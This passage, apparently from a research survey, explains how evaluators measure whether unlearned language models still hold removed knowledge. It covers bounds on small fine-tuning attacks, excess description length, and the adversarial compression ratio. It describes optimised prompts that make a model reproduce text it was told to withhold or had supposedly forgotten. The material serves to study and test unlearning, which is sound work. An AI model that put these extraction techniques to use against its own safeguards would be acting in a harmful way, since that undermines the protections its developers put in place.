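An evaluator can also limit how much information an attack supplies by limiting how many parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap. A logistic curve described the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

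This suggests a way to make the accounting work even when the attacker trains on the hazardous text itself. If the attack can change only $k$ parameters, each stored with $b$ bits, it can add at most $kb$ bits about the answers, whatever the text contains:

$$I(\theta', Y) \le I(U(\theta), Y) + kb.$$

If the evaluator chooses which parameters to train without looking at the answers, ten 16-bit parameters can supply at most 160 bits. On 1,273 questions with unrelated answers, 160 bits could raise a model with none of the answers in its weights to about 44%, so a higher average score would prove that some of the answers were in the weights before training.

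With 100 parameters, the bound is 1,600 bits and the corresponding score is about 87%. This bound probably far overstates the information the attack can supply, because training seldom uses the full precision of a number. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits, enough for a score of about 47%. But their figure comes from whole models trained on controlled sets of facts, and it may not hold for a few parameters tuned in a finished model.

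An attack this small may also fail to reverse unlearning, particularly if the unlearning method changed many weights. The paper's gap between pretrained and fine-tuned performance differs from a loss caused by unlearning, and it includes whatever full fine-tuning taught the model. The paper presents the number of trained parameters only as a potential way to distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching.

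### Bits absorbed during training

Capacity only sets an upper limit on how much information a model can absorb from fine-tuning, so researchers have also tried to measure how much it does absorb. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer with a high predicted probability takes few bits and an unlikely one takes many. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical.

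The total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured before the model trains on it. Some of those bits describe details that don't help with new questions. Donoway and colleagues subtract them by using the final model's loss on a separate test set from the same distribution. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

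where $\ell$ is the loss in bits, $\theta_{i-1}$ the weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ the final weights.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, the loss from random guessing, and finish with 0.5. One improves abruptly after ten questions, so its EDL is $10 \times 1.5 = 15$ bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000, so its average excess loss is 0.75 bits and its EDL is 750 bits. Their final scores are the same, but the abrupt improvement is more typical of an ability the model already had.

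*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion experimental paper, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. EDL per example falls as the dataset grows in elicitation, but in teaching it tends to rise at first, because a model may need to train on many parts of a skill before it can generalise. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified model, with $K$ concepts to learn, EDL per example peaks after about $1.79K$ examples.

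The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that changed what models knew before the task. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching models a skill such as multiplication turned a later task that used it from teaching into elicitation, lowering the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Like a comparison with a never-trained model, this experiment links the pattern to prior knowledge, so researchers don't have to infer that knowledge from the pattern alone.

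They also found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once it has to store too much information per trained parameter. The threshold was about 0.01–0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. These thresholds are empirical and have no theoretical explanation, so they shouldn't be treated as universal.

On average, a yes-or-no label can provide at most one bit about which of several rules governs a task, because the mutual information between a label and a rule can't exceed the label's entropy. Donoway and colleagues overstate this part of the theory when they claim that such a label can provide many bits. A rare label can provide more than one. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" identifies the rule and provides three bits, but Alice also needs three bits to send that label. This overstatement doesn't undermine the definition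 of EDL. A few bits can still improve thousands of answers if they select among abilities the model already has.

Whether such an improvement proves that the model had stored knowledge depends on the target. A short rule can produce any number of correct sums, so a model that did not know the rule may learn it by absorbing a few bits and then give many more correct answers. Because no short rule produces hundreds of independent birth years, a never-trained model fine-tuned on some random birthdays and tested on others has an expected EDL of about zero, or below zero if training makes its guesses overconfident. An unlearned model that still stored the birthdays could have a positive EDL, because training on some of them would lead it to produce the others too.

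EDL also depends on the training procedure and on how unlearning changed the model's predictions. Suppose unlearning has made the right answers very improbable, so that the loss starts at 10 bits per question and falls evenly to 0.5 over the first 100 questions. The EDL is then 475 bits, nearly all of it from undoing the suppression. The facts may have been in the weights throughout, even though such a high EDL looks more like a sign of new learning. Resistance to fine-tuning also raises EDL, because it keeps the loss high for longer.

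Learning the format of the answers can also raise EDL early in training. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself or teaching the format first. They add that EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve but doesn't show whether the improvement comes from understanding, memorisation or a statistical shortcut. EDL is best used to compare an unlearned model with a never-trained model under the same training.

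### Compressing text into a short prompt

The adversarial compression ratio applies similar accounting to a single passage. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define it for a passage $y$ and a model $M$ as

$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|},$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly $y$, and the bars count tokens. They treat a passage as memorised if the ratio is above 1. For example, two optimised tokens, added to a request for a famous quotation, made Llama-2-7B-chat produce a particular sentence of about twenty words. When they instructed the model not to give famous quotations, it refused the ordinary request, but another short optimised string still produced the sentence.

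They also found that several unlearned models could reproduce the supposedly forgotten text at ratios not much lower than before unlearning. When the passage is long and the prompt very short, this is good evidence that the model still stores the text.

However, the threshold of 1 has no exact meaning in bits. An optimised token can carry about 15 bits when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while a good language model may need only 3 bits per token to encode ordinary prose it has never seen. A 20-token sentence would then take 60 bits, which four prompt tokens could hold, so the ratio could in principle reach 5 without memorisation. In practice, the search seems to use prompts much less efficiently. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that text published after a model's training had low ratios. They also mention a better threshold, which is the compression achieved by another language model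 known never to have trained on the passage.

The search may not find the shortest prompt. It starts with five tokens, removes one after each success and adds five after each failure. If it misses a shorter prompt, the ratio will be too low, so a low ratio is weak evidence that the text is gone. The ratio can also be high without memorisation when a rule generates the text, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

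This measure works poorly for short facts. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, no prompt can be shorter than it, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Feng and colleagues instead counted how often a sufficiently short string made a model give the right answer. But they searched specifically for strings that produced the right answer to each question, and even one token can carry the two bits needed to identify a letter. A tester should therefore run the same search for the wrong options. If equally short strings produce those as easily, success with the right option is no evidence of knowledge.

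Feng and colleagues recommend the ratio as a strict test. A positive result strongly suggests that information is present, while a negative result leaves the question open. Their recommendation is sound for long, distinctive passages, but much less so for one-word or one-letter answers.

### Declaring an information budget

Feng and colleagues also propose that evaluators measure how much information an attack injects and hold attackers to a fixed budget. They acknowledge that their measures are heuristic.

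A limit on an attack's capacity in bits is easy to state and check. If the limit is lower than the number of bits needed to reach the final score, the evaluator can infer that the model already stored some of the facts, provided that cues don't make the answers predictable. This inference doesn't require a comparison with a model that was never trained on the facts. But large capacity is a bad reason to forbid an attack. A million tokens about unrelated birthdays supply no information about the tested birthdays, and excluding them could prevent the evaluator from finding facts that the model still stores. Limiting only the information about the answers would avoid this problem, but nobody can calculate that amount exactly for real facts.

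Disclosure is the more useful half of the proposal. Evaluators can report which tested answers the attack used, whether it had access to the base model, how many parameters it trained and how many settings they compared by test score. Other researchers can then work out what information the attack could have supplied and which control it needs. An evaluator estimating the danger from a realistic attacker should still run the attack without a budget, because a real attacker won't be limited by one.
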